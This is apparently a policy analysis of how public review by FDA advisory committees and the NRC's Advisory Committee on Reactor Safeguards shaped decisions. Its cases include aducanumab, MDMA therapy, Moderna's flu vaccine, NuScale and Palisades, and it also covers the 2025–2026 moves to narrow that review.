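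This is the committee's own assessment. It includes promises, and it weights a request for clearer wording the same as a request for a new safety system. A committee can score high by asking only for what the staff will accept, and in some reviews this committee asks for nothing. In its letters on the six early site permits issued since 2000, it recommended an action only once.

That one recommendation concerned Grand Gulf, a site in Mississippi. The committee wanted the NRC staff to be more explicit about the danger of explosions from transport accidents on the Mississippi River. The staff asked the applicant for more information and analysis, and recorded the result in the final safety evaluation report. This is stronger evidence of influence than a decision that matches a vote, because the staff had completed a draft before the committee objected, and they changed their work afterwards.

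The nuclear industry complains mainly about delay. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, has called the reviews "lengthy." Bowen and colleagues measured the time from the staff's draft to the committee's letter as a share of total licensing time.

| Type of application | Average time from acceptance to permit or licence | Time from draft evaluation to ACRS letter | Share of total time |
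|---|---|---|---|
| Early site permits (six) | 45 months | 2.4 months on average | 5.3% |
| Combined licences (eight) | 85 months | 2.5 months on average | 2.9% |
| Construction permits (Hermes and Hermes 2) | About 24 and 14 months | 3.1 and 1.4 months | 12.7% and 9.8% |

The committee's reviews therefore made up about 3 to 11 percent of licensing time, using the average for the two construction permits and excluding any time the staff spent making changes afterwards. Including that work at Grand Gulf raises the committee's share to 16 to 24 percent. But the staff took one to five months to finish their reports on the other five sites, where the committee had asked for nothing, so much of the extra time at Grand Gulf would have passed anyway. Some of the committee's review time may not delay the licence if the separate environmental review finishes later.

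The committee cost $5.4 million to run in fiscal year 2023 and produced 22 reports. In that year and three earlier ones, the average cost per report ranged from $183,000 to $245,000. These averages are rough because a report on a complete reactor design can take dozens of meetings, while one on a narrow technical topic may take two. In 2023, about 73 percent of the money paid for the federal staff who support the committee and 15 percent for its members.

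The largest gap in these figures is the work that reviews create for NRC staff and applicants. The NRC does not publish how many hours its staff spend preparing for the committee and answering it, and applicants do not publish their costs. Bowen and colleagues think these costs could equal or exceed the committee's budget. They ask the NRC to disclose its staff time and the committee to estimate the charge for each type of review. Their timings mostly predate the committee's recent efforts to work faster, so new reviews may take less time.

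### Tracking objections

To measure contestability directly, researchers would list each distinct objection that outsiders raised before a decision. For each one, they would record whether the advisory committee discussed it, whether the agency answered it, and whether it changed the decision, the drug's label or the conditions of the licence. To learn about timing, they would need to do the same for objections that outsiders raised only after similar decisions. An agency could make the comparison much more reliable by choosing at random which briefing documents to post two days ahead and which to post seven days ahead.

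None of the studies described here did this. Forrest and colleagues screened more than 10,000 records on drug approvals, and none of the 15 studies they included followed individual objections. Rand's team did not design its study of testimony to measure the effect on votes or decisions. The team is now interviewing committee members and former FDA employees about whether patients' testimony influences them, and asking speakers whether they felt fairly heard. The answers will be useful, although people do not always know what changed their minds.

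Much of the material for a better study is already public. FDA transcripts record what speakers said and how members responded. The NRC's documents would allow a more precise comparison. A researcher could look for an objection in the transcript of an open ACRS meeting, check whether it appears in the committee's letter and the staff's reply, and then compare the draft safety evaluation with the final one.

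## Drug cases: what public FDA review changed and what happened without it

The FDA follows most committee votes, but that agreement cannot show whether publishing the arguments early made a difference. Individual cases sometimes can, if we look at what outsiders could read before the decision, who used it, what they objected to, and whether the FDA then acted differently. An Alzheimer's drug, a therapy using MDMA and a flu vaccine all went through public review. In 2025, by contrast, the FDA cancelled a meeting on a muscular dystrophy drug, and it changed the warnings on hormone therapy after hearing from a panel of invited experts.

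### Aducanumab: the joint document and the vote

Biogen's aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company ran two large trials with identical designs, Study 301 and Study 302, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. When Biogen analysed further data, Study 302 appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but Study 301 still showed no benefit.

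The FDA and Biogen then worked through the data together. In *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), staff of the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce used more than 500,000 pages of documents to reconstruct this work. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019.

For the committee meeting on 6 November 2020, the FDA and Biogen wrote one joint briefing document instead of the usual two. The FDA had previously done this only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. Sponsors normally see the FDA's critique before the public does, but the FDA also gave Biogen guidance on the company's own sections. In October, FDA staff asked Biogen to take a paragraph that the agency had written and move it into the company's part of the document.

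The FDA posted the document two days before the meeting. Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab* reported that the agency considered Study 302 persuasive even though Study 301 had failed, but that its statistical reviewers dissented and called for a new trial. The joint format therefore left the disagreement visible, but it may have made the disagreement easy to underrate, since Biogen's shares jumped after the posting. Still, Osborne (2020), in *Biogen's aducanumab adcom to mull statistical significance*, found Wall Street divided about the drug's chances.

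The committee voted on four questions, and the FDA let members answer "yes," "no" or "uncertain." *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab* (Oakes, 2020) reports the results.

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does Study 103, a small early trial, provide supportive evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
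| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the underlying disease process? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Taking everything together, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Members objected to the first question because it asked them to ignore a failed trial with the same design as the successful one. They reasoned that the positive result was as likely to be the fluke as the negative one, according to Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*. Scott Emerson, a biostatistician on the committee, called the FDA's presentation "terrifically one-sided" and complained that Tristan Massie, the agency's statistician, had not had a chance to present his own analysis. At least three members thanked Massie by name.

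Massie's dissent clearly mattered to the committee. Publication helped a different group of critics, but committee members would have received the dissent even if the FDA had published nothing, because the agency let its statisticians write down their disagreement and send it to outside experts.

On 9 December 2020, six months before the decision, Public Citizen (2020) wrote to the FDA and the health department's inspector general to ask for an investigation of the collaboration. It based its complaint on Biogen's press releases and on the joint document, which it called unprecedented. It sent a second letter in January, and the FDA started an internal review.

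The review was complete on 30 May 2021, eight days before the FDA approved the drug. It concluded that the early contacts with Biogen had been appropriate, a finding the company quoted in its defence, according to HealthDay's *Congressional Report Slams FDA, Drugmaker Over Approval of Alzheimer's Drug Aduhelm*. But it found that the collaboration had "exceeded the norm in some respects" and that the joint document was inappropriate when FDA offices disagreed so strongly. It recommended using joint documents only when the agency had a unified view of the data. Public Citizen's objection was therefore sound, and the FDA had largely accepted it before the decision. The public learned this only in December 2022, when the House committees released the review.

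### Aducanumab: approval on a new argument

The negative vote did affect the FDA's reasoning. In April 2021 an internal council of senior FDA officials also gave unfavourable feedback on ordinary approval. The FDA then turned to accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as the amount of amyloid in the brain, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

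The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval on 7 June 2021. The same day, Billy Dunn, who led the agency's neuroscience office, explained the decision to the committee's chairman in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (Dunn, 2021). He wrote that the committee's doubts had led officials to consider accelerated approval, which the meeting had "not directly discussed" because it focused on clinical benefit. He argued that the drug clearly reduced amyloid and that the reduction was reasonably likely to help patients.

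The FDA's decision can reasonably be defended. Accelerated approval exists for drugs whose benefit is still uncertain, and no committee member had voted against the evidence that aducanumab affected the disease process. Soon after the meeting, a neurologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital had suggested "some form of 'conditional approval'" in a comment on Alzforum. He also thought the committee had not had enough time to settle why the two trials disagreed.

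But the approval depended on whether removing amyloid helps patients, which is a separate question from whether the drug removes it. Alzforum reported that committee members had doubted the link, noting that plaque removal correlated only weakly with slower decline. The FDA never asked them to vote on that link.

The FDA also had time to consult the committee again. It told Biogen about the switch to accelerated approval on 28 April, 40 days before the approval, and it needs to give only 15 days' notice of a meeting. Reassembling eleven experts that quickly would have been difficult, but the FDA could have posted the new argument and invited written comments. Instead, it published its answers to the committee with the approval, when outsiders could no longer influence the decision. According to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*, the reviewers tried extensively to rebut the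 members' criticisms and cited data from two other experimental Alzheimer's drugs in support of aducanumab.

One of those drugs, lecanemab, later slowed patients' decline in a trial with 1,795 participants. This result gives some support to the FDA's theory about amyloid, but it cannot show whether aducanumab worked or whether the agency had enough evidence in 2021.

Three committee members resigned within weeks. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, called the approval "probably the worst drug approval decision in recent U.S. history." In August, the health department's inspector general announced an inquiry into the accelerated approval route more generally.

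Criticism after the decision also had some effect. The FDA had approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages. A month later, after complaints from doctors and others, the agency narrowed the label to those stages. It made an easy correction and left the approval in place, as the worked example of reversal costs would suggest.

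People outside the FDA did more to limit the drug's use. Several large hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer it. In April 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in approved studies. Biogen had hoped for peak sales of $18 billion a year and took in $3 million in 2021. Pink Sheet's *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?* notes that the company later decided to end the confirmatory trial and give up the drug's licence. The committee's public record probably helped hospitals and insurers limit the drug's use, because they already had eleven experts' assessment of the trials. Their own specialists could also have read the published data after the approval, however.

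### MDMA-assisted therapy

In December 2023 Lykos Therapeutics, then called MAPS Public Benefit Corporation, asked the FDA to approve MDMA (ecstasy) combined with psychotherapy as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder. In two trials, patients who received MDMA with therapy improved more than those who received a placebo with the same therapy.

The FDA posted its briefing document on 31 May, before a committee meeting on 4 June. Its reviewers acknowledged the improvement but pointed out that most patients could tell whether they had taken MDMA, so their expectations might explain part of the improvement. They also criticised Lykos for not systematically recording effects such as euphoria, data the agency needed to judge the risk of abuse.

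Critics at the open public hearing alleged that people running the trials believed so strongly in the treatment that they had discouraged participants from reporting harm. They also brought up a case of sexual misconduct by therapists in an earlier trial. Other speakers, including patients who credited the therapy with saving their lives, urged approval.

The committee voted nine to two that the data did not show the treatment was effective, and ten to one that its benefits did not outweigh its risks. On 9 August the FDA declined to approve it and asked for another large trial. The next day the journal *Psychopharmacology* retracted three papers based on the earlier trials, citing unethical conduct at one site.

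The FDA's own scientists had published the problems with expectations and missing data before any of the critics spoke, and those problems could explain both votes without the allegations of misconduct. Some supporters of the therapy have since blamed the rejection on a small group of activists, but they overstate the activists' influence.

The critics still contributed information that the briefing document could not. A statistician can find a blinding problem by reading a summary of the trial, but learning that participants felt pressure to report good results requires contact with the participants. The hearing let people who had that contact tell the committee what they knew while the decision was still open. But it was a poor place to test their claims, because each speaker had only a few minutes and nobody could cross-examine them.

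### Moderna's flu vaccine

The dispute over Moderna's flu vaccine, mFlusiva, began before the FDA had agreed to review it. The vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), which causes cells to make flu proteins that the immune system learns to recognise. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had repeatedly criticised this technology and cancelled about $500 million in funding for mRNA vaccine projects.

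In February 2026, Moderna announced that the FDA had refused to start a review of its mRNA flu vaccine. The letter, signed by Vinay Prasad, who ran the agency's biologics centre, objected only that Moderna had compared its vaccine with a standard-dose flu shot, which Prasad did not consider the best available care. Moderna answered that the FDA had said it preferred a high-dose comparison but had agreed that a standard dose was acceptable, according to CIDRAP's *Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine gets thumbs up from federal vaccine panel*.

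Moderna published the letter, so outside experts could examine Prasad's reason. CIDRAP's *The FDA refused to review a flu vaccine, contrary to evidence* called the reason flimsy and noted that the stronger vaccines are preferred for people aged 65 and over. The trial had also included people aged 50 to 64. Eight days after the refusal became public, Moderna and the FDA agreed on an amended application, as BioSpace's *FDA Reverses Course on Moderna's mRNA Flu Shot Application, Promising August Decision* reported. Moderna would seek ordinary approval for the younger group and accelerated approval for the older one, with a further trial to follow.

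This was the largest change in the case, and it came four months before the committee met. It came after the company, which had a strong interest in publishing the letter, disclosed it. The law firm King & Spalding (2026) saw the episode as evidence that the public can learn little about how the FDA uses such refusals.

The FDA posted its briefing documents on Tuesday 16 June, two days before the meeting, and journalists read them differently. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*, described the agency's scientists as sceptical. Fierce Biotech (2026) wrote that the documents boded well for Moderna, since the staff had found "no major deficiencies" in the evidence of effectiveness. Both readings have some basis, because the staff also asked the committee to consider whether the comparison was right, whether one flu season was enough, and whether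 immune responses could predict protection in older people.

At the meeting, Raval and Brennan (2026) presented the FDA's analysis, *FDA Review of Efficacy, Immunogenicity, and Safety of mFlusiva (mRNA-1010)*. Among roughly 40,000 people aged 50 and over, 411 in the mFlusiva group caught flu, compared with 557 in the standard-dose group, a reduction of about 27 percent. In a second trial, people aged 65 and over produced more antibodies after mFlusiva than after a high-dose vaccine, which partly answered Prasad's objection. But about 58 percent of mFlusiva recipients had side effects such as fatigue or headache, compared with 32 percent of those who had the standard shot.

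The two reviewers, Raval and Brennan, also showed the committee a result that an opponent of mRNA vaccines could easily have used. Across four trials with about 36,000 people in each group, 23 people who received mFlusiva died of an unspecified cause, compared with nine in the other group. The reviewers considered a link with the vaccine unlikely because total deaths were about equal, only three of the 23 had occurred within 28 days of vaccination, and almost all the people who died had cardiovascular or metabolic risk factors. Publishing the numbers with the explanation lets critics dispute the explanation, which is much better than leaving someone to discover the imbalance later and allege a cover-up.

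Members questioned the short follow-up, the side effects and the lack of data on very frail people and those with weak immune systems. All nine then voted that the benefits outweighed the risks in both age groups. At the open public hearing, Michael Abrams of Public Citizen urged the FDA to convene its committees more often (Kim, 2026, *Key FDA committee unanimously recommends its first vaccine since 2023*). The FDA had consulted this committee on 21 of the 44 vaccines it approved between 2000 and 2019.

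The FDA approved the vaccine on 5 August (CBS News, *FDA approves Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine after initial pushback*). It gave ordinary approval for ages 50 to 64 and accelerated approval for older people. The amended application had requested these same terms, so the meeting had no visible effect on them.

It may have made the approval easier to defend, but Prasad and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, had also left before the meeting. Bloomberg Law's *Moderna mRNA Flu Vaccine Wins FDA Advisory Committee Backing* (2026) described the vote as part of a wider retreat from their decisions. New leaders who wanted to approve the vaccine could have done so without the committee.

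### Cancelled meetings

Capricor Therapeutics makes an experimental treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that progressively weakens the muscles. Nicole Verdun, who led the FDA's work on cell and gene therapies, arranged a committee meeting on it for July 2025. Prasad cancelled the meeting and later fired Verdun, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026). The FDA rejected the treatment that July.

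The FDA held no advisory committee meeting, so it did not have to publish briefing documents, and patients and independent scientists could not compare its objections with Capricor's evidence before the decision. The agency later published its rejection letter and Capricor published a reply, but only the company had a formal way to continue the argument with the FDA. A committee might well have recommended rejection too, but patients would have had a chance to hear the reasons and respond before the FDA decided.

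Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for short-sightedness in children, had a similar experience. In July 2025 the FDA told it to prepare for a September meeting, then said in August that no meeting was necessary. By then the company had spent millions of dollars on consultants and rehearsals. The FDA rejected the drug in October because it did not consider the benefit clinically meaningful, a question on which parents and eye specialists could have offered useful views.

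In March 2026 a senior FDA official, speaking anonymously on a press call arranged by the government, criticised UniQure's treatment for Huntington's disease. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Lawrence that officials should either give their reasons under their own names or say nothing. She thought a committee meeting would have been the best way to handle the dispute. Three months later, under new leadership, the FDA agreed to let UniQure apply for approval using its existing data.

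The anonymous call disclosed one side's conclusions before a decision, but it did little to make them contestable. Reporters had no document to check, and UniQure could not question the official in public.

### Panels of invited experts

While the FDA was cancelling committee meetings, Makary convened a new type of panel. The first, in July 2025, discussed menopausal hormone therapy, whose labels carried boxed warnings. Another discussed selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, a common class of antidepressants, during pregnancy.

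*Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements* (Craven, 2026) summarises Joseph Daval and Aaron Kesselheim's comparison of these panels with advisory committees. Committee members serve extended terms, are screened for conflicts of interest before each meeting, and discuss and vote on the agency's questions. The experts invited to the panels appeared once, gave short talks, and did not have to answer any question as a group. The FDA did not screen them for conflicts beforehand.

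Makary wanted to remove the boxed warning from hormone therapy before the panel met. Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research and attended the panel, said in KFF Health News's *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs* that the FDA had called it hastily. The public could not review the materials or comment on them. In November the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warnings, and Makary said the change was "based on" the panel. By February 2026 the FDA had approved new labels for six products.

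The new labels may be justified, since the panellists presented evidence as well as opinions. But Makary had chosen an audience whose views he largely knew, and Lerner and Tetlock's review suggests that people in this position have little incentive to examine their own reasoning. Daval and Kesselheim similarly argue that the FDA now seeks advice "after it has decided what to do".

They also argue that the panels may be unlawful. But FACA's openness rules cover only advice from a group. In 1993 a federal appeals court held that the act applies when an agency asks people for advice as a group rather than as individuals.

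The FDA's description of its panels closely fits that exception. As Worst Pills, Best Pills quotes it, the panels review the evidence and "individual experts may offer their recommendations for regulatory action." This wording supports the agency's best legal argument, which is that it is listening to several people separately and has not asked for joint advice. Daval and Kesselheim suspect that officials chose the wording for this reason. They think a court could disregard it because the FDA presents the panels as having the authority of a committee.

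Kesselheim is one of the three advisers who resigned over aducanumab, so he is not a neutral observer of the FDA. But Genevieve Kanter, who studies the committees and had no part in the article, told Craven that people who follow the agency generally consider the panels unlawful. She doubted that anyone had enough to gain from suing. A successful suit might only force the FDA to publish more and screen for conflicts, and still let it cite panels to support policies it had already chosen.

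The legal argument seems weaker than the practical one, which is that Makary used the panel to justify a decision without giving critics the documents or a turn to speak. If he had asked each expert for a separate memo, FACA probably would not have applied, and the public would have seen even less.

### What each case adds

| Case | What outsiders could read before the decision | Main objection | What changed |
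|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab | A joint briefing document with the statisticians' dissent, but not the argument for accelerated approval | One trial contradicted the other | The FDA changed its grounds and still approved the drug |
| MDMA therapy | The FDA's critique and Lykos's case | Patients knew what they had taken; critics also alleged misconduct | The FDA rejected it, as its own critique would have suggested |
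| Moderna's vaccine | The refusal letter, then both briefing documents | The FDA's reason for refusing did not fit younger adults | The FDA accepted an amended application; the later meeting changed nothing visible |
| Capricor's treatment | No briefing documents | Outsiders could not respond to the FDA's specific reasons | The FDA rejected it |
| Hormone therapy warnings | No materials for the panel | Critics said the panel was one-sided | The FDA removed the warnings as Makary had wanted |

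Aducanumab is the most instructive of the drug cases about procedure. Early publication exposed the FDA's original argument to effective criticism, and the agency dropped it. The FDA then relied on an argument that nobody outside the agency had tested. Requiring an agency to publish again when it substantially changes its grounds would let outsiders test the new argument before the decision, though it would cause some delay.

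These cases are all controversial, so they are a poor guide to the average drug. They also differ in too many ways for the table to isolate the effect of public review. Capricor's treatment might have failed even with a sympathetic committee, and a committee might have supported the change to the hormone warnings.

### Should committees still review individual drugs?

The cancelled meetings reflected a policy as well as individual disputes. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from asking experts to vote on particular drugs. He argued that such meetings were a tremendous amount of work for the companies and the agency. He thought they were mainly useful for showing the public how the FDA worked, and that the rejection letters the agency had just begun to publish now did this too.

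Peter Lurie, the former FDA official who had earlier written about the committees' value for public trust, supported publishing the letters but rejected the comparison. He told KFF Health News that the public learns from a letter that the FDA has turned a drug down and why, whereas at a meeting the agency asks for advice before it decides. Robert Califf, who had run the FDA under two presidents, said its staff found it extremely useful to hear other experts' views in time to take them into account. Fernandez Lynch added that an outside expert might ask a question that neither the company nor the agency had considered.

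Lurie is right about the timing. Rejection letters would also fall short even if openness after the decision were all that mattered, because the FDA sends one only when it declines to approve a drug. Aducanumab's approval produced no such letter. The FDA does publish reviews of drugs it approves, but neither those reviews nor the letters can replace a discussion before the decision.

Tidmarsh's point about the work involved is stronger. Califf had suggested that committees might deliberate without voting, and Lawrence found that some FDA staff considered certain meetings unnecessary, such as those held when managers wanted political cover. A health department spokesman told her that companies had complained about the cost. Yet several companies had publicly asked for meetings, and the main drug industry association called the committees "an important resource". The industry seems to dislike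 unexplained rejections even more than the cost of preparing for meetings, and Sydnexis faced both.

Tidmarsh wanted committees to work on general questions instead, such as which outcomes a trial of a Duchenne drug should measure. This is a good idea, because companies could use the answers before spending money on a trial. The Moderna dispute might not have happened if a committee had already decided which flu vaccine a new one should be compared with. But committees would still need to review some individual drugs, because they cannot find a problem specific to one application by discussing general questions. The FDA could not have learned from a general discussion of Alzheimer's trials how to interpret two identical studies with opposite results.

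The anonymous official on the UniQure call criticized committees more harshly, calling them slow and costly and saying that members "do not do their homework". The official also mentioned conflicts of interest. These are a problem on some committees, but they are a reason to screen members more carefully, and the FDA had stopped doing even the usual advance screening for its invited panels.

Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the drug centre after Tidmarsh left, told Lawrence that open meetings matter most when politicians might influence the agency. Zuckerman was more cautious and saw no point in convening a committee if officials had already made up their minds and filled it with people who agreed with them.

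### The restart in 2026

In July 2025, FDA advisers voted ten to one that two companies had not shown that the antipsychotic Rexulti works for post-traumatic stress disorder. The FDA rejected that use in September. After the July meeting, the agency held no committee meeting on an individual drug for nine months.

The FDA scheduled its next two advisory committee meetings for 30 April 2026, both on cancer drugs from AstraZeneca. In BioSpace's *FDA's end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*, Rob Albarano, a consultant, said that two meetings on one day did not yet amount to a lasting change. The agency was still short of staff and stable leadership, and some of its leaders remained sceptical of committees. The Moderna meeting in June was a more convincing sign of change, because the FDA took a politically difficult product to outside experts when it could have decided alone.

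On 30 September 2026 the FDA (2026) began a nationwide search for new committee members, including scientists and consumer representatives. It called the committees a "cornerstone" of a transparent, science-based process, a sharp change in tone from Tidmarsh's remarks a year earlier. Filling vacancies should make it easier to hold meetings, particularly in specialised fields where few experts are free of conflicts of interest.

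Three FDA officials told Lawrence in March that the White House now had to approve new appointments to the committees, a task that career staff used to handle. If this continues, the administration could fill the committees with people who share its views. If it did, critics would still regain the documents and the hearing, but the advisers would be less willing to listen to them.

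## Reactor cases: what public ACRS review changed and where it was narrowed

The ACRS must report publicly on every new power reactor, so critics of reactors have a more dependable chance to raise objections than critics of drugs do. Companies have also changed their designs after reading the committee's letters. But since May 2025, the Trump administration has tried to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum. In 2026 the committee spent six months discussing a major rule with NRC staff in closed sessions before it held a public meeting.

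### Early letters that changed designs

Some of the clearest effects came in the first decade after Congress required publication. Bowen and colleagues describe a 1959 review of a reactor at Piqua, Ohio, that was cooled by an organic liquid instead of water. The ACRS wrote that it could not consider the project free of "undue public hazard" without a more substantial containment system, and the applicant accepted this.

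In its 1964 review of the Connecticut Yankee plant, the committee raised the danger of control rod ejection, in which pressure inside the reactor forces a rod out of the core and the chain reaction suddenly speeds up. Designers of large water-cooled reactors then made changes to prevent it. Two years later, the committee complained that too little work had gone into emergency planning, and the regulator eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans. The link between the committee's complaint and these requirements is weaker because other events could also have led to them.

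None of these changes depended on outsiders reading the letters. PRDC had promised more tests in 1956 after seeing a confidential report, so a private letter can also change what a company does. The later cases are better evidence of the effects of publication because people outside the NRC and the industry took part.

### AP1000: an answer to an outside expert

In March 2002 Westinghouse asked the NRC to certify the AP1000, a large water-cooled reactor. Certification approves a standard design, so companies can build it at different sites without arguing about the whole design again. The ACRS had reviewed a smaller version, the AP600, in 1998, and for the AP1000 it concentrated on what Westinghouse had changed to produce more power.

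The committee discussed the AP1000 at 19 meetings. It concluded that most of its findings about the AP600 still applied, but that several of the changes from that design needed more analysis. NRC staff proposed ways to resolve these concerns, and Westinghouse updated the design. In its final review in 2004, the committee was satisfied that all the issues it had raised had been answered.

An academic at Duke University had also raised concerns about the reactor. According to Bowen and colleagues, the committee discussed them and considered one technical issue in particular. It disagreed with the academic because it thought the values in Westinghouse's safety analysis were already conservative enough, meaning more likely to overstate the danger than understate it.

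The academic lost the argument but got a reasoned answer from specialists at a time when the NRC could still refuse to certify the design. Other experts could read that answer and dispute it.

Still, the committee answered by choice, and a university expert is the kind of critic it was most likely to take seriously. A resident with the same worry might not have known which number in the safety analysis to question. The answer also covered only design-basis accidents, the ones engineers must design a plant to withstand. It did not address rarer, more severe accidents.

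### NuScale: a favourable letter with open questions

NuScale Power applied in December 2016 to certify a small reactor that would produce 50 megawatts of electricity. Between 2016 and 2020 the ACRS discussed NuScale at 40 meetings, some before the company applied, and wrote 27 reports. Early on, the committee identified possible safety problems that spanned several chapters of the staff's evaluation and that a reviewer responsible for a single chapter might have missed.

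Boron dilution was one of the problems. The reactor's cooling water contains dissolved boron, which absorbs neutrons and helps limit the chain reaction. When this water boils, most of the boron stays behind, and the steam condenses into water that contains very little. In some accidents, the diluted water could collect in one part of the reactor and later flow into the core.

The core would then have less boron to absorb neutrons, and the chain reaction could restart after shutdown, which engineers call a return to criticality. A reactor still gives off some heat after it shuts down, and the emergency cooling has to remove it. A restarted chain reaction would add to that heat, and the fuel might overheat.

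In its 2020 report, the committee concluded that NuScale's design could be built and operated without undue risk to the public, but it also listed several issues that might be significant and asked to examine them again later. This is a counterexample to the candour objection, because a committee that feared publicity could have endorsed the design and kept its reservations for a private conversation, as some ACRS members did in 1956.

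NuScale returned in 2022 with a 77-megawatt version. It had changed the design to deal with boron dilution and a return to criticality, and supplied a summary of tests on equipment such as certain valves. The committee reviewed these changes and recommended approval, which the NRC gave in May 2025.

The letter was probably not the only reason for the redesign, since NuScale needed a new approval anyway to raise the power by more than half. But from 2020, the company and anyone else who had read the report knew what the same committee would ask about next time. The corrections were also cheap because nobody had built one of the reactors yet. They could have cost far more if a utility had started construction based on the 2020 report.

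### Palisades: callers and cracked tubes

The Michigan residents who called in to the September 2025 ACRS meeting on Palisades were concerned about a restart that no US nuclear plant had attempted before. The plant's owner began considering reopening it in early 2023, less than a year after it shut down.

One safety problem was cracking in the plant's steam generator tubes. These thin tubes carry hot, radioactive water from the reactor through a separate supply of water, which boils into steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water can leak into the steam system and may escape the plant, bypassing the containment building.

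In a report published after the meeting, the committee found the restart plan sound but warned that conditions particular to Palisades might have increased stress corrosion cracking, which occurs when metal is under strain in corrosive water. The committee advised NRC staff on how to resolve the problem and said it would monitor the restart and early operation to check that its findings still held.

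Bowen and colleagues present the meeting as an example of public participation. It shows that the public had access to the committee, but it is weaker evidence that they influenced it, because the cracks were already on the agenda and the committee might have given the same advice if nobody had called. Residents who opposed the restart did at least get a published account of the cracking from experts who did not work for the plant's owner, which they could later use to question the owner and the NRC.

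### An order to do the legal minimum

President Trump had signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025, a little over three months before the Palisades meeting. The order directed the NRC to rewrite its regulations and license reactors faster. It also required the agency to cut the ACRS's personnel and functions to the minimum required by law, and to focus the committee's reviews of permits and licences on issues that are "truly novel".

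These two instructions partly conflict. Section 182b of the Atomic Energy Act requires the committee to review every new power reactor, including repeat copies of a familiar design. The order can narrow what the committee examines within each application, but only Congress can let it skip an application. Bowen and colleagues also point out that the order does not specify who decides what is novel.

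Greg Halnon, the committee's chairman, described its narrower role when he opened a public meeting on 8 July 2026 (NRC, *737th Meeting Advisory Committee On Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)*, official transcript, 2026). The committee now gives priority to new reactors and to new or revised safety standards, and pays particular attention to issues that are "unique, novel, and noteworthy". It considers other safety matters if the commissioners ask.

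A future case like Palisades might therefore depend on the commissioners. A restarted plant is not a new reactor, although the country's first restart was certainly novel. The committee's promise to keep watching the plant is also hard to reconcile with an order to do only the minimum.

The committee has also become somewhat smaller. The transcript lists nine members, compared with 12 in 2023 and 10 in 2020, and the law allows 15. A smaller committee is more likely to lack a specialist in some part of a new design.

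The NRC has gone further with existing plants, exempting the licence renewals for Perry, in Ohio, and Clinton, in Illinois, from the committee's review. It could do this without asking Congress because the requirement for the committee to review renewals is in the NRC's own regulations.

It is reasonable to argue for less review of renewals because the NRC has handled many of them. Bowen and colleagues, who generally defend the committee, suggest that the agency reconsider the review requirement. After reviewing eight renewal applications, the committee had already chosen to drop the subcommittee meeting and shorten the full committee's discussion, which cut the time that applicants and NRC staff spent with it by two-thirds.

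Even a shorter review gave the public an open meeting and a letter, and an exemption removes both. People who live near an ageing plant can still use the NRC's other procedures, but they can no longer read what an independent group of specialists thinks of the staff's work.

### The July 2026 rule and the closed sessions

The largest rule to come out of the executive order so far shows how the public can lose access even when the committee does conduct a review. The proposal combined 17 sets of changes to how the NRC licenses reactors, chooses sites and oversees safety. It is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*).

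The ACRS sent the NRC its views on 24 July. In *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the committee acknowledged "a number of closed Subcommittee Engagements" with NRC staff over the previous six months. The full committee's meeting on 8 July was open, but much of the detailed discussion had taken place by then.

Bowen and colleagues had anticipated this kind of problem in April. Another executive order, signed in February 2025, requires the NRC to submit its rules to the White House for review and brings new limits on sharing drafts publicly. The committee is supposed to review proposed safety standards, and FACA generally requires it to meet in public. Closed subcommittee sessions would let the NRC show members the text without publishing it, which may be why the NRC used them.

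NRC staff had released an unofficial version of the proposal during the week before the meeting. Because of the Independence Day holiday, outsiders had only a few business days to read it, not much more than the FDA's two. The staff had not yet published the rest of the package, including a cost-benefit analysis and 22 draft regulatory guides that explain how a company can comply with the rule. Many of the committee's detailed comments were about these guides, which outsiders at the meeting had not been able to read.

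| | Ordinary review of a new reactor | Review of the July 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee discussions | Usually open, at least in part | Closed sessions over six months |
| Main document | The staff's draft safety evaluation | An unofficial text of the rule, released the week before the meeting |
| Public comments at the meeting | Members of the public can speak in open sessions | Three people spoke, with a limit of three minutes each |
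| What follows | The committee's letter, the staff's published response and the final evaluation | The committee's letter, a 45-day period for written comments and a final rule |

An earlier rule is a fairer comparison than a reactor application. While the NRC was preparing Part 53, new licensing rules for advanced reactors, its staff publicly released draft text to support discussions with the ACRS. They labelled it unfinished and warned that managers and lawyers had not completed their reviews. The NRC has therefore already shown that it can publish a draft without presenting it as official policy.

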